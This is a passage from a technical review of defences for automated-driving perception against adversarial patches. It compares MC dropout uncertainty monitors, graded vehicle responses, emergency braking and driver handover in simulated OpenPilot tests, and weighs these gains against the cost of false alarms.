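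As the car approached the patch, confidence in the lane lines fell sharply. This made the original planner rely more on the predicted path, which was itself bending the wrong way. Jiao and colleagues therefore used the fall in confidence as a switch. The modified system works as follows:

1. It combines the confidences l and r of the two lines into c = l + r − lr and compares c with a threshold.
2. If c is too low, a second network estimates the uncertainty of 192 points along the lane lines. It adds the variance of 20 dropout passes, with a dropout rate of 20%, to a variance that represents noise in the data.
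3. The system moves each line inwards by one standard deviation. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular safe area.
4. The planner averages the two shifted lines, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. It then mixes the result with OpenPilot's original path, which gets a weight of c.
5. The controller steers to stay within the shifted lines and brakes if the car is above a set minimum speed.

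For example, if the two lines have confidences of 0.1 and 0.2, c is 0.28, so the new path gets 72% of the weight and the original path 28%. The system also stores the outputs of the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and under attack uses the one with the highest confidence. This helps with brief disturbances, but one patch in the study was 96 metres long, and a car at 20 m/s takes 4.8 seconds to cross it.

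The team first tested the system on recorded motorway images, shifting each image to match the simulated car's position. The original OpenPilot strayed more than 1.5 metres, and the modified version reduced the maximum deviation by about 67%. They then connected OpenPilot to LGSVL, a driving simulator, so that steering and braking affected the images it received next. The car drove at 20 m/s towards patches at three positions. The attacker could alter between 25% and 100% of a patch's pixels. The table gives the reduction in sideways deviation compared with the original OpenPilot.

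| Share of the patch the attacker could alter | Patch at 40 m | Patch at 80 m | Patch at 120 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59% | 67% | 76% |
| 75% | 66% | 91% | 82% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 72% |
| 25% | 61% | 66% | 66% |

The modified system strayed 0.1 to 0.4 metres, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 metres for the original, and kept the car in its lane every time. This is good evidence that a car can respond usefully without knowing exactly what is wrong. It is weaker evidence for MC dropout, because the modified system also braked and reused earlier outputs, and the simulator tests did not measure how much of the improvement came from the dropout passes. The attack also appears to have targeted the original OpenPilot rather than the modified system.

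MC dropout helps in this system only after low confidence triggers the switch. If a patch misleads the model without lowering its confidence, the car follows the wrong path however much the dropout passes disagree. The formula for c makes this more likely, because one confident line is enough to keep c high. For example, if the two lines have confidences of 0.9 and 0.2, c is 0.92.

An engineer could make MC dropout a real second line of defence by letting high variance trigger the response too. This might need little extra computation, because the published pseudo-code already runs MC dropout on every frame, although the system's description says the second network starts only after an anomaly. With 20 passes, the system still processed about 20 frames a second. Jiao and colleagues do not report how often confidence falls when there is no attack, for example on roads with worn lane markings.

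### Defensive Perception and graded responses

*Defensive Perception*, a 2023 design by Vogt and colleagues, uses the dropout score to trigger the vehicle's response directly. A monitor around a segmentation network compares the score with several thresholds. Crossing the lowest could trigger a notification, crossing a higher one could slow the car, and crossing the highest could bring it to a safe state. Vogt and colleagues designed the monitor for unfamiliar conditions and did not test any attacks.

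They trained the network only on daytime or clear-weather images from BDD10K, a collection of driving scenes, then measured whether images with larger segmentation errors also had higher uncertainty scores. With five dropout passes, the rank correlation (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.77 at night, 0.71 in rain, 0.68 at dawn and 0.66 in snow. It was 0.68 on daytime images and 0.74 in clear weather, so the score tracked errors about as well in unfamiliar conditions as in familiar ones.

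That correlation is encouraging for a reliability monitor, but it does not show where to set the thresholds or how many false alarms they would cause. Vogt and colleagues also did not connect the monitor to a driving car, so the staged responses remain a proposal.

One way to save computation is to run one dropout pass per frame and compare the outputs of consecutive frames. In tests on videos at 30 frames a second, the average score over nine frames was 0.065, compared with 0.035 for nine passes on a single frame. At lower frame rates it rose to as much as 0.118, because the scene changed more between frames. Driving faster would probably have the same effect, so a fixed threshold could cause more false alarms at higher speeds.

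A controller can also respond gradually instead of waiting for the score to cross a threshold. In *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024) used two cameras and a deep ensemble to estimate the distance to the car in front. Conformal prediction turns the ensemble's uncertainty into a margin, and the controller plans for every distance within it. If the estimate is 30 metres with a margin of 3 metres, the car must also be safe at 27 metres. In simulation, the controller tracked its target speed and kept a safe distance, even in conditions absent from the training data.

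However, small margins in distance can produce a large margin in relative speed. The system calculates relative speed from two successive distances, so the margin for speed is the sum of their margins divided by the time between frames. If each distance has a margin of 0.5 metres and the frames are 0.1 seconds apart, the relative speed is uncertain by 10 m/s in either direction.

### Tests of braking and driver intervention

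The value of a warning depends on whether the vehicle's response works under attack. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested this in simulation with a newer version of OpenPilot. They imitated patches by changing the perception model's output. One attack made the car in front seem 10 to 38 metres farther away, another bent the planned path, and a third did both. They ran 120 simulations of each attack, and every run without an intervention ended in an accident.

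The table gives the share of accidents that each response prevented. The simulated driver watched the road constantly and reacted to danger after 2.5 seconds. The command limits block unusually strong acceleration and braking.

| Response | Distance attack | Steering attack | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Emergency braking with attacked data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
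| Driver alone | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and independent braking | 100% | 53% | 52% |

Emergency braking worked perfectly against the distance attack when it had its own sensor, but rarely when it relied on the attacked data. A warning from MC dropout would therefore be of limited use if the braking system got its distances from the same attacked model.

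Adding safety mechanisms sometimes made the outcome worse. Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and emergency braking together prevented only 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute this mainly to emergency braking, which overrides the driver. But the command limits may be the cause, because the prevention rate was only 38% with the command limits alone and rose when they added emergency braking. Either way, engineers need to test these mechanisms together.

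Wu and colleagues tested a different response, recovering a hidden stop sign so that the car could stop normally. In simulation, neither mode of AdROD missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, the on-demand mode occasionally missed one, more often when perception processed only 5 to 10 frames a second. Waiting for three missed frames takes 0.15 seconds at 20 frames a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels 1.7 metres. At 5 frames a second, the wait is 0.6 seconds and the car travels 6.7 metres.

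In another test, on camera recordings from a real vehicle at 20 km/h, the more effective of two patches hid the sign from the undefended detector in 76% of frames. With the defence, that fell to 31% in continuous mode and 35% in on-demand mode. This test did not include braking. *RACF* (2026) describes trials in which a physical test car has to brake for a stop sign under attack, and braking too late counts as a failure even if the car eventually stops. Each setting has only 20 encounters with a sign, so even a run with no failures would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 14%.

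### The price of false alarms

Most alarms will probably be false, so the response to an alarm must be tolerable when nothing is wrong. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that every unnecessary intervention reduces the system's availability. Needless braking can also cause a rear-end collision.

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) show in *Centaur* how much progress a vehicle can lose by responding to uncertainty with caution. They took a driving model that scores thousands of possible paths and replaced its choice with a cautious path whenever its uncertainty was too high. With four different uncertainty measures, the score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 98.4 to between 99.1 and 99.7. But the score for progress along the route fell from 86.5 to between 8 and 13, and the overall score fell from 90 to about 65.

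One proposed solution is to adjust the model while the vehicle is driving so that its uncertainty falls. This raised the overall score to 92.6 in tests that did not include attacks. It may be risky under attack, because the adjustment could make the model confident in a false scene and remove the warning.

Handovers are less reliable if the driver is not paying attention. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 78% of accidents from the steering attack, compared with 40% for a driver who took 3.5 seconds. Frequent false alarms could make drivers react more slowly. The warning also has to come early enough. The uncertainty methods that Grewal and colleagues tested in a simulator predicted most failures several seconds ahead, which would give many drivers time to react, but those failures did not come from attacks.

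Some systems reduce needless switching by requiring more evidence before they change modes. The uncertainty monitor in *AutoAgent0* (2026) intervenes after three high-risk updates in a row and returns to normal after five low-risk ones. These separate rules keep the car from switching back and forth when the score hovers near the threshold, but waiting for three high-risk updates gives a short attack more time to work.

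An attacker may also want the car to stop. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports patches that brought three simulated driving agents to a halt. If an uncertainty alarm triggers a full stop, such an attacker could also succeed with an underconfidence attack. A carmaker could limit the damage by letting the alarm only slow the car and requiring an independent sensor to confirm the danger before a full stop. But if an attack has hidden a pedestrian from that sensor too, the car would slow down and keep going.
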